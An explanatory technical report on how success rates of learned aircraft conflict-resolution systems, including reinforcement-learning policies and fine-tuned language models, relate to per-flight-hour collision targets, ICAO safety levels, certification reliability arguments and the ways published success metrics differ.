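# Deriving per-flight-hour safety bounds for learned aircraft conflict-resolution systems from success rates

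## How aircraft are kept apart and where learned systems come in

Aircraft conflict resolution means noticing that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other and changing the direction, height or speed of at least one of them in time. Air traffic controllers do most of this work by radio. Since the 1990s, airliners have also carried equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. Researchers are now training neural networks to resolve conflicts, often for delivery drones and air taxis.

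A learned system gets its decision rule from training on examples or simulated flights, whereas an older system follows rules that engineers wrote. Its developers usually report a success rate, for example that the aircraft did not come dangerously close in 98% of simulated encounters. Aviation authorities set their safety targets in accidents per flight hour, and the target for collisions is near one per billion flight hours. Converting a success rate into an accident rate per flight hour requires several further assumptions, any of which may be false.

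Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision every eight or nine years. The collision of a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 was the first in nine years. The rate for American general aviation, which is mostly private flying, is far higher, at about one in 4 million hours.

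### Three layers of separation

Strategic separation happens before take-off. Planners lay out routes and schedules so that few aircraft meet. For instance, eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights take even ones.

Tactical separation handles the encounters that remain after planning. A controller watches the traffic on radar and tells pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes what the British air traffic company NATS teaches trainees for en route airspace. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Trainees also learn to give each instruction so that aircraft would still meet these minimums if no further instructions followed. In less structured airspace, such as the circuit around an airfield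 without a control tower, pilots keep clear of each other by sight.

The last layer is collision avoidance. Equipment on board detects an impending collision and instructs the pilots directly, mostly within the final minute. It works alongside the controller, but pilots follow its instructions over the controller's. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to the equipment stops giving that aircraft separation guidance.

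### The course of an encounter

Suppose two jets are converging at the same altitude. The jet that a system controls or advises is the ownship, and the jet it must avoid is the intruder. Their encounter is the period when they are close enough for a conflict to be possible, and it begins while they are still many miles apart.

Two aircraft are in conflict when their projected paths breach the required separation within a set look-ahead time. A small turn or change of speed at this stage will resolve the conflict. If nobody acts, the result is a loss of separation, in which the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 ft of height between them. They may still miss each other by miles. In a near mid-air collision, or NMAC, they pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision.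 Simulations therefore count NMACs as a stand-in for collisions, which lets engineers treat each aircraft as a point.

The time between these events depends on geometry. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the last 5 miles in about 19 seconds, and the cockpit equipment may well sound an alert before they lose separation. A jet flying 60 knots faster than the one ahead takes five minutes to close the same distance.

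Researchers also adjust the distances to suit the aircraft they study. Some work on small drones uses a smaller NMAC volume, since the standard one reflects the size of crewed aircraft.

### Rules, tables and trained networks

Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which runs on hand-written rules. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. To choose the advisory, it first calculates how much vertical separation a standard climb and a standard descent would each give, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that gives more. It then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that gives the required separation.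 In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the candidates range from "limit climb" to a descent at 2,500 ft per minute. The mildest that suffices is a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. When both aircraft have TCAS, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so that the aircraft move in opposite directions.

Earlier modelling cited by Katz and colleagues found that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft instead followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS's rules are also hard to amend, because changing one threshold can shift the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways that are difficult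 to predict.

Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For the version that gives vertical instructions, engineers describe a situation by five quantities: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They attach a large cost to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and fills in the expected cost Q of each action *a* in each situation *s*:

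Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that situation *s* leads to situation *s′* after the action. The sum is over all next situations *s′*, and the minimum is over the actions available in *s′*. In flight the sensors never determine the situation exactly, so the software weights the table's entries by the probability of each situation and selects the action with the lowest average cost.

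The table is optimal for the model behind P, up to the coarseness of its grid. That model includes random intruder accelerations, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and a random delay before the pilot responds. If real intruders fly differently, the table is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

A policy is any rule that turns an observed situation into an action. Learned policies replace the table with a neural network that has many adjustable weights. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in simulated traffic, and a formula scores the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely, and the cycle repeats over many simulated flights. The designers choose the scoring formula and the traffic, but they don't specify what to do in a given conflict.

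*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The network receives the ownship's speed and the relative position and velocity of each intruder, and it outputs one of three speed advisories: 5 knots faster, 5 knots slower, or no change. When no conflict is predicted, the reward rises as the aircraft nears its desired speed. In a conflict, the network receives a penalty that grows as the predicted loss of separation draws nearer. After a loss of separation, it receives a further penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer together. The penalty for an NMAC, which Aziz and Wei define by a single radius of 500 ft, is 100 points. They leave the vertical escape manoeuvre to TCAS or ACAS X, so the network belongs to the tactical layer.

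Language models are a newer candidate. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated 20 to 30 delivery drones at a time over the city of Frisco, Texas. They used if-then rules to label each situation "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". They then turned about 38,000 situations into written prompts and trained Qwen-Math-7B, a mid-sized open model, to give the same answers as the rules. The trained model had significantly fewer NMACs in simulation than the untrained one. But it is in effect a copy of a rule-based resolver, so it has no obvious way to be safer than those rules. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. This improved coordination, but the resulting model was less robust when the other drones followed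 different policies.

Without such training, language models do badly. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of nine models as controllers. The best configuration scored 0.31 out of 1 for word overlap with a human controller's transmissions. The models often sounded like controllers while making the wrong decisions, and the study recommends keeping them outside the control loop.

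### What is in service in late 2026

TCAS is compulsory on larger airliners worldwide. The airliner version of ACAS X has completed standardisation and has its own US equipment standard. Before standardisation, its developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated it for nine months in ordinary operations across the United States.

On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using SMART, the AI system most in the news, at the three main airports around Washington. According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the software analyses schedules, weather and capacity to predict congestion before flights depart, and controllers remain responsible for separation. FAA staff review every recommendation, and local managers can decline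 it, according to an agency release quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The tool is meant to reduce delays, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that it is not meant to improve safety. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by 12 November SMART covered all 22 en route centres, the facilities that handle traffic between airports, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. SMART still belongs to the strategic layer, so its record will provide evidence about delays but very little about whether a neural network can resolve a conflict.

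Human controllers still make the decisions in the tactical layer. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates those decisions. The nearest, in their view, is Eurocontrol's ARGOS, a prototype that relies on heuristics and was not yet in operation. Their project tests software agents on exercises from the NATS trainee course, and human instructors mark the results. The first two agents they assessed were a rule-based program and a numerical optimiser, not trained networks. Aziz and Wei, like Sharifi and colleagues, tested their learned policies in simulation. There is therefore no operational record for learned resolvers, and a safety argument for one has to start from test results.

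### The inference and its premises

The argument examined here starts from a resolution rate, the share of test conflicts that end without the failure the study counts. Six premises link that rate to the conclusion that aircraft using the system will have no more than a certain number of collisions per flight hour.

1. **The test counts the right failure.** The target concerns collisions. A test may count losses of separation or NMACs instead, and then someone has to establish how often the counted event ends in a collision.

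2. **The encounter rate is known.** A system that fails in 2% of encounters will fail often in crowded airspace and seldom in empty airspace. An hourly figure requires the number of relevant encounters per flight hour, before the system acts.

3. **The tests are numerous and independent enough.** A short test can miss a rare failure by luck. A thousand runs over the same few route layouts also carry less information than a thousand unrelated encounters.

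4. **The tests resemble real traffic.** Test encounters come from route layouts that researchers design or from an encounter model, a probability distribution over aircraft trajectories. Aziz and Wei themselves warn that a policy trained for one airspace structure may fail in another.

5. **Intruders behave as modelled.** A simulated intruder does what its program allows. The crew at Überlingen flew against its advisory.

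6. **The other protective layers fail independently.** It is tempting to multiply the resolver's failure rate by the chance that the controller misses the conflict and the chance that TCAS fails too. That is legitimate only if the failures have separate causes. Controllers' radar and TCAS both take an aircraft's height from its transponder, the radio unit that answers their signals, so one faulty transponder can mislead them both.

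## How a per-flight-hour safety target is set

Two aviation safety limits are each set at a few events per billion flight hours. One, in certification rules, covers disastrous equipment failures on a single type of aircraft, and the other, set by air traffic authorities, covers collisions between aircraft in a given airspace. The limits come from separate calculations, and a learned resolver could meet one while exceeding the other.

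### One in a billion for one failure

The best-known figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, comes from certification guidance for commercial aircraft. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where it comes from. The guidance calls a failure catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby takes a type with 100 aircraft in service:

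100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

He then supposes that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in all. If the fleet is to fly 10⁷ hours without any of them, their combined rate can be no more than about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each failure is allowed a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

At exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, each of the hundred catastrophic failures has about a 1% chance of occurring in the life of the fleet, so the expected total is one catastrophe. Under the guidance, such probabilities are only aids to engineering judgement.

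This calculation covers one failure condition of one aircraft type and does not account for other traffic. A fault in a resolver leads to a collision only if another aircraft is in the way, and two aircraft can also collide when everything on board works. The result also depends on fleet size. A delivery company with 10,000 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year for ten years, would accumulate 10⁸ flight hours, and the same reasoning would give 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

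### Targets for a whole airspace

Collision targets started from accident records. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998) traces the idea of a target level of safety, the highest accident rate an authority accepts, to Britain in the late 1950s. The Air Registration Board had to decide whether airliners could land automatically in bad weather. It studied nearly twenty landing accidents and found that airlines had about one per million landings. It then required a predicted failure rate of no more than one in ten million, pessimistically assuming that every failure would be fatal. The board valued this kind of analysis for comparing designs, though it knew the analysis was of little use for establishing how safe a system was in absolute terms.

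The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, later looked for a figure covering all causes of accidents. In a joint study, several countries compared deaths in factories, on railways and on roads with deaths in the air. They concluded that between one and six fatal accidents per 10 million flying hours might be appropriate, with this total divided among mechanical failures, collisions and other causes.

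ICAO's target for en route collisions is now 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each dimension of separation (sideways, lengthwise and vertical). The three together come to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 2.5% to 15% of the values in the earlier study's range. FAA/EUROCONTROL count one collision as two fatal accidents because two aircraft are lost, so 5 × 10⁻⁹ allows one collision per 400 million flight hours in each dimension.

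Most of the radar separation distances that controllers use today predate any per-flight-hour safety target. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the American three-mile minimum of about 1950 was a compromise between controllers, who wanted less, and pilots, who wanted more. The five-mile minimum followed in 1953 for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar, almost certainly because distant aircraft appeared as wider arcs on the screen. No official record shows that anyone used a probability model. A loss of separation therefore means that aircraft came closer than a minimum that was not based on a calculated collision risk.

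In *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, Brooker (2004) later judged the existing target for radar separation over-cautious. He proposed 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ fatal aircraft accidents per flying hour, noting that it agreed with the guidance on catastrophic system failures. His figure equals Rushby's, but it limits accidents from one cause across an airspace.

### How an authority checks an airspace against its target

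The Southeast Asia Safety Monitoring Agency, SEASMA (2026), tested four routes over the South China Sea against the 5 × 10⁻⁹ target, using traffic from 2025. Its formula for lateral risk, with the terms that are zero on these routes left out, is:

N = P_y × P_z × (λ_x / S_x) × E × [V/λ_x + v_y/(2λ_y) + v_z/(2λ_z)]

N is the number of fatal accidents per flight hour. P_y is the probability that two aircraft on routes 50 nautical miles apart overlap sideways, and P_z, set at 0.538, is the probability that aircraft at the same assigned level overlap in height. E, at 0.097, measures how often a flight has opposite-direction traffic alongside it within S_x, 120 nautical miles. The λ terms are the length, wingspan and height of a typical aircraft. The bracket converts the aircraft speed V and the relative sideways and vertical speeds, v_y and v_z, into the rate at which aircraft pass through each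 other's space.

With SEASMA's inputs, the product of all the factors except P_y is about 0.24 per hour, so the routes meet the target if P_y is below roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸. SEASMA estimated a lateral risk of 0.156 × 10⁻⁹, about a thirtieth of the target.

No accident record could confirm that estimate, because aircraft spend only about 55,000 hours a year on these routes. At exactly the target rate, they would average one fatal accident about every 3,650 years. The agency therefore relies on the model and on reports of smaller errors. It received six such reports for 2025, four of which involved crews deviating sideways without clearance, in several cases to avoid bad weather.

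For lengthwise separation, the model also includes the time a controller needs to intervene. In the normal case this is 240 seconds: 30 to recognise the conflict, 15 to compose a message, 90 to send it, 30 for the pilot to react and 75 for the aircraft to respond. Two slower cases, which allow for lost or late messages, take 630 and 810 seconds. An automated resolver might save most of the first 45 seconds, but the other delays would remain. All three cases end with an intervention and differ only in delay. None of them covers a controller who chooses the wrong manoeuvre, the failure that matters most for a learned system.

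Vertical assessments do account for bad decisions. They estimate technical risk, which comes from errors in height-keeping equipment, separately from operational risk, which includes mistakes by crews and controllers. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) put technical risk at 0.101 × 10⁻⁹ and operational risk at 1.41 × 10⁻⁹, fourteen times as much. In the corridor between Europe and South America, the monitoring agency SATMA allows half of the 5 × 10⁻⁹ total for technical risk. Its provisional estimates for 2025 put technical risk below 10⁻¹³, so nearly all of the estimated risk was operational. A learned resolver would take over the kind of decisions that already account for most of the vertical risk.

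### Targets beside the record

Jet transports currently have one collision per 650 million flight hours, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to Katz and colleagues, the rate has fallen by a factor of nearly one hundred since 1970, while jet traffic grew eightfold. American general aviation has one collision per 4 million hours, about 160 times the jet rate. GAPAN's *Sense and avoid for RPAS and UAS* (2012), a paper from the British guild of air pilots, reports a still higher rate for British flying of all kinds, about one mid-air collision per million hours over 32 million hours of flying between 1999 and 2008.

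| Figure | Per flight hour | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Certification guidance (Rushby) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | One catastrophic failure condition in one aircraft type |
| Radar separation, proposed (Brooker) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | Fatal aircraft accidents |
| ICAO separation target | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Fatal accidents, in each dimension |
| Jet transports, observed | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Collisions |
| US general aviation, observed | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collisions |
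| UK flying of all kinds, observed (GAPAN) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Collisions |

The jets' good record doesn't show that the separation layer meets ICAO's target without TCAS. Even if every collision destroyed two jets, their rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, a fifth of ICAO's limit (the three allowances combined). But the jets had TCAS on board, and ICAO's method excludes its benefit. Multiplying the rate by 8, the modelled benefit when one aircraft has TCAS, gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the limit. The comparison is rough, because the record also includes flying near airports and the target applies to en route airspace.

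The record is also too short to show small changes. Without the Washington collision of January 2025, the observed rate for the nine years leading up to it would be zero instead of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. In *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?* (2007), Brooker wrote that the drawback of a very safe system is that its underlying collision rate is hard to estimate and changes in that rate are hard to detect. If a learned resolver doubled the risk to jets, the accident statistics might not show it for decades.

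FAA/EUROCONTROL prefer to count accidents per flight hour because the result reflects the risk to someone on board, whatever the volume of traffic. An annual count varies with traffic. When they applied an assumed rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour to 1995 traffic, the chance of a collision each year was 1 in 23 in European airspace and 1 in 4,357 in the quiet airspace between Australia and New Zealand.

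A fixed hourly target becomes harder to meet as traffic grows. Most analyses find that collisions rise with the square of the number of aircraft, so doubling the traffic doubles the collisions per flight hour. A resolver that barely met its target would then have to halve its failure rate to keep meeting it.

### From an airspace target to a budget for the resolver

ICAO treats the three protective layers differently when it calculates risk, according to rules quoted in the NASA report *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025). Strategic planning reduces the need for separation to "a designated level", so it determines how many conflicts reach the resolver. The separation layer then has to meet the target by itself, because collision avoidance, though still part of safety management, "will not be included in determining the calculated level of safety" for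 separation.

Suppose an airspace has a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and its planners assign a fifth of that, 1 × 10⁻⁹, to wrong or late decisions by the resolver. The rest covers navigation faults, surveillance errors and crews who don't follow instructions. Crediting TCAS with a factor of 8 would raise the resolver's limit to 8 × 10⁻⁹, more than the target for the whole airspace. ICAO's rule forbids that credit, so the calculation doesn't need to assume that the resolver and TCAS fail independently.

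The size of the share depends on judgement. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* describes a European scheme for air traffic providers that work together. Its designers started from worldwide accidents between 2000 and 2009, corrected for traffic growth, and assumed that each air traffic unit has 100 hazards. They added a tolerable band spanning a factor of ten, for margin and flexibility. Assuming 50 hazards would have doubled the allowance for each. Rushby's example also has 100 failures, and in both cases the round number affects the answer as much as any measurement does.

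The overall European figure has equally informal origins. Eurocontrol's ESARR 4 requirement set a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for accidents that air traffic management directly causes, and *Quantitative Safety Levels* describes how states and providers derived their own targets from it. Spriggs (2017) recalled the number's origin in *A different Historical Question*, a mailing-list post from a NATS address. Someone calculated accidents per flight from a selected set of data, and someone else applied an improvement factor to get 2.31 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by an assumed average flight of 90 minutes and rounding up gave 1.55 × 10⁻⁸. A reply in the same thread quotes him as adding that he had lost his references and that the requirement was by then obsolete in the European Union. His account is from memory, but the figures in it are consistent with each other.

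### Absolute and relative targets

Every target so far is an absolute number of events per flight hour. Collision avoidance engineers more often use a relative measure, the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A system that cuts collision risk by a factor of 8 has a risk ratio of about 0.125.

Jamoom, Canolla and colleagues, in *UAS Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity*, argue for using absolute measures to assess the sensors that let drones avoid other aircraft. They borrow two measures from satellite navigation. Integrity risk is the probability that the system gives no timely warning when a hazard is present. Continuity risk is the probability of an unplanned interruption, which for a drone mostly means a false or early alert. For landing in near-zero visibility, the integrity standard allows one undetected hazardous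 failure per billion approaches, while continuity requirements can be around one in a million.

A risk ratio is far easier to estimate than an absolute collision rate, because the risks with and without the system come from the same simulated encounters and some errors in the simulation cancel. But the ratio alone does not show how high the collision rate is. With a ratio of 0.1, an airspace that would have one collision per million hours without the system has one per 10 million with it. That is lower than the rate for American general aviation, but still about 65 times the jet rate. An absolute target removes this ambiguity, though using one requires knowing how often aircraft meet in the airspace concerned.

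A relative target also requires a choice of comparison. GAPAN reported that under British policy, drones were to match the demonstrated safety of crewed aircraft, but that the policy gave no number. The permitted collision rate varies by a factor of about 650 depending on whether "crewed aircraft" means jet transports or all British flying. For a learned resolver, the natural comparison is the controller it would replace, handling the same traffic.

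### Rules for drones and automated separation

American standards for drones begin with a boundary. The right-of-way rules tell pilots to remain "well clear" of other aircraft, which a computer can't apply without numbers. Jamoom and colleagues set out the definition in the draft standard for detect-and-avoid systems, the equipment that replaces a pilot's eyes on larger drones. A drone is no longer well clear when three conditions hold together:

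- the time to closest approach, adjusted for slow closing speeds, is 35 seconds or less;
- the predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less;
- the height difference is 450 ft or less.

The system must give a warning at least 15 seconds before an intruder enters this zone. The FAA has since issued technical standard orders for such equipment, according to Wing and colleagues. The equipment works over short time horizons and has no information about the other aircraft's intended route. By contrast, automated traffic management for small drones in the United States mainly resolves conflicts between planned flights, often before take-off.

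Learned resolvers belong between the two. Wing and colleagues found in July 2025 that American regulations contained no basis for approving automation as an operator's means of separation, and they proposed one, called Required Conflict Management Performance. An operator would show the regulator how well its whole system performs, including surveillance, communication and navigation as well as the software that picks the manoeuvre. The regulator would approve a minimum separation based on that performance, so an aircraft with a weaker system would have to keep further away from others. If an aircraft approved for 1 mile met one approved for 2, they would stay 2 miles apart. No pilot or controller would act as a backup if the system made a mistake.

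Approval would tie a system's performance to a safety outcome, either absolute, such as NMACs per flight hour, or relative to a process already in use. Operators would start with large separation distances and be allowed smaller ones as evidence accumulated. Extra distance compensates for errors of position or timing, but it helps less when a network turns an aircraft the wrong way, unless the network corrects itself in the extra time available. The proposal is also qualitative, with no formula for converting a system's measured performance into a separation distance, which a developer with a 98% resolution rate would need.

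ICAO is revising its method. *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (Perks, 2026), written for the international federation of controllers' associations, lists new guidance on determining separation minima among the separation panel's tasks. The panel is also adapting its model of intervention times to remotely piloted aircraft, whose radio links add delay.

### Whether software should have a numerical target

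*Quantitative Safety Levels* reports Eurocontrol's view that numerical targets stop organisations from interpreting words such as "improbable" differently and give manufacturers a clear goal. A safety target must also be numerical to be divided into budgets.

Software can have a failure rate, although a common objection is that it can't because it doesn't wear out. Rushby argues that a faulty program fails whenever circumstances trigger the fault, and that those circumstances have a probability. The same holds for a trained network, which may handle almost every conflict but fail in one unusual geometry. Its failure rate is the rate at which traffic produces that geometry, so it will change if the traffic changes.

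The harder problem is evidence. Random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, Rushby writes, but 10⁻⁹ is far out of reach. The aviation guidelines of the time, DO-178B, therefore asked developers to show that software correctly implements its requirements. The number of objectives rose with the severity of a failure:

| Worst result of a failure | Software level | Objectives | Associated rate per hour |
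|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 57 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | B | 65 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | A | 66 | 10⁻⁹ |

Rushby asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and why one more should improve it by the same factor again. The main addition at the top level is a stricter coverage test, which must show that each condition in the program affects the outcome on its own. This test suits neural networks poorly because a network usually runs the same arithmetic on every input, and its decisions depend on the values of its weights. A few tests may therefore exercise all of the code but reveal little about how the network handles conflicts. The guidelines also assume there are written requirements to check the code against, and a learned resolver has none for individual conflicts.

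Rushby favours an idea from the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. Instead of estimating how often critical software fails, an assessor estimates the probability that it contains any fault that could ever cause a failure. Even if faulty software failed every time, the chance of failure couldn't exceed the chance that the software is faulty:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect)

The bound might be small for a program that engineers have proved correct. But a network that failed in 2% of its test encounters is certainly imperfect, so its bound is 1, which gives no information.

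The idea is more useful for a simple monitor that watches the network and takes over when it detects danger. Two programs may fail in the same situation, so multiplying their failure rates is unsafe. But Rushby cites a proof that an assessor may multiply the main system's failure probability by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the network fails in 2% of conflicts and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails in at most 1 conflict in 50,000. To count as perfect, the monitor must always find a safe manoeuvre once the network has gone wrong, and in a fast head-on encounter there may be none left.

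## What a conflict-resolution success rate counts

In the example of the network and its monitor, the 2% failure rate was a share of conflicts. Researchers also publish shares of test runs, aircraft and time, and may call any of these the success rate. Some count every loss of separation as a failure, while others count only NMACs. Some also count an aircraft that stays safe but never reaches its destination.

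### One test, seven figures

Suppose a developer tests a resolver in 100 episodes (all numbers in this example are invented). Each episode is a 10-minute simulator run with 10 aircraft, all controlled by the resolver. Each aircraft should reach the end of its route as the episode ends. The test therefore covers 1,000 aircraft and 600,000 aircraft-seconds.

The simulator records 400 conflicts, and 20 of them become losses of separation. The losses occur in 16 episodes, involve 40 different aircraft and last 15 seconds each. Four of them are also NMACs, each in a separate episode. Another 50 aircraft have no NMAC, but the resolver sends them on such long detours that they run out of time. The developer then repeats the same episodes with the resolver switched off, and 16 NMACs occur.

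| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts without a loss of separation | 380 | 400 conflicts | 95% |
| Conflicts without an NMAC | 396 | 400 conflicts | 99% |
| Episodes without a loss of separation | 84 | 100 episodes | 84% |
| Episodes without an NMAC | 96 | 100 episodes | 96% |
| Aircraft that complete their route without an NMAC | 942 | 1,000 aircraft | 94.2% |
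| Time steps outside a loss of separation | 599,400 | 600,000 aircraft-seconds | 99.9% |
| Risk ratio | 4 NMACs with the resolver | 16 NMACs without it | 0.25 |

The first measure in the table is the intrusion prevention rate. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, define it as

IPR = (n_conflict − n_LOS) / n_conflict

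where n_conflict is the number of conflicts and n_LOS the number that become losses of separation. The measure can mislead in dense traffic, because a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may create another with a third aircraft, which adds to the denominator. Say the resolver in the example caused 100 of its 400 conflicts itself and then resolved them all. A calmer resolver would face only 300 conflicts. With the same 20 losses of separation it would score 93.3%, which is lower than 95% even though it caused less trouble.

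A per-episode success rate depends on how many conflicts each episode contains. If a resolver succeeds in 95% of conflicts and each outcome is independent, it gets through four conflicts without a loss of separation 81% of the time, and through ten 60% of the time. A developer can therefore raise the per-episode rate by making the episodes shorter.

Success rates per time step are high for almost any system, because aircraft spend most of their time far apart. If the resolver in the example had failed in all 400 conflicts, the aircraft would have spent 12,000 of their 600,000 seconds too close together, and the resolver would still have scored 98%.

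### What published results count

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) report a 98% success rate for a resolver that flew on a full-size aircraft. They trained a network to steer one aircraft around one intruder in the horizontal plane and then back to its route. The network's output is converted into a path of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the aircraft's existing controller follows. The intruder never reacts or changes its intended path, and the network receives perfect information about both aircraft.

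The 98% comes from a simulation of over 10,000 random starting conditions, not from the team's 2021 demonstration on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State. In the other 2% of simulated cases, the aircraft couldn't get back on track while keeping a safe distance. The 2% is not a collision rate, because this criterion combines safety with navigation. In most of the failures, the aircraft had started too close to the intruder. Osipychev and colleagues consider the number of failures relatively high and write that the system is not designed to work alone and needs a safety layer on top.

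A success rate that combines safety with arrival can hide large differences in safety. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing random noise in steps. They chose this design so that the policy could keep several manoeuvres available for the same conflict. The policy controls one aircraft's heading, speed and flight level among dozens of intruders that fly straight at constant speed. An episode succeeds if the aircraft reaches its waypoint without an NMAC, defined here as coming within 0.2 km of another aircraft at the same level.

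In medium traffic, with 36 intruders, the diffusion policy succeeded in 96.9% of 1,000 episodes. A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in 96.0%. Although these success rates are similar, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occurred in 3 episodes with the diffusion policy and 39 with PPO. Most of the diffusion policy's failures were timeouts, in which the aircraft was still flying when the episode ended.

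Two other algorithms in the same test had almost the same NMAC rate but very different success rates. Rainbow-DQN had NMACs in 4.0% of episodes and succeeded in 92.5%. TD3 had NMACs in 4.6% and succeeded in only 4.4%, because most of its flights ran out of time. Losses of separation, for which Li and colleagues set a threshold of 10 km, don't affect the success rate. In light traffic, four of the five policies scored 100%, although each lost separation in 0.2% to 0.9% of episodes.

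The count of NMACs also depends on how often a simulator checks the distance between aircraft. In this simulator, a time step represents about 30 seconds, in which an intruder flying at 800 km/h covers 6.7 km. The NMAC zone is 0.4 km across. If a simulator compares positions only once per step, two aircraft can fly through each other without adding to the count.

Aziz and Wei report average amounts instead of a success rate, and their results show how the choice of measure can change the winner. They compared versions of their speed-advisory network with one, two and three transformer layers, over 1,000 episodes:

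- The two-layer version had the fewest NMACs, with 0.001 per episode. The one-layer version had 0.002 and the three-layer version 0.037.
- The one-layer version had the least time in loss of separation, at 678 seconds per episode summed over all pairs of aircraft. The three-layer version had 966 seconds and the two-layer version 1,153.
- The three-layer version kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed in 72% of time steps, against 69.8% for one layer and 65.2% for two.

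Aziz and Wei preferred the one-layer version for its combined safety record. Its average of 0.002 NMACs per episode could come from fewer than 0.2% of episodes, since one episode can contain several. The simulated aircraft can hover, and in the least structured airspace, Aziz and Wei removed an aircraft from the simulation if it had lost separation and could slow to a stop. A removed aircraft can't have an NMAC, so this rule may have lowered the count.

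In the language-model study, the success rate was much lower for whole flights than for single decisions. Sharifi and colleagues trained a model to copy their rules, and it chose the correct action in 88% of the situations in a separate test set. They then gave it control of 10 drones in each of three traffic layouts, alongside other drones that followed the rules directly, and ran each layout 10 times. In the three layouts, 77%, 62% and 52% of the model's drones finished without an NMAC.

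At 88% accuracy, if every wrong decision led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 23% of the drones would have had one after two decisions. A flight involves many more decisions, so most of the errors must have been harmless. The 88% figure doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. The untrained model made the right choice 27% of the time, and between 5% and 20% of its drones got through safely.

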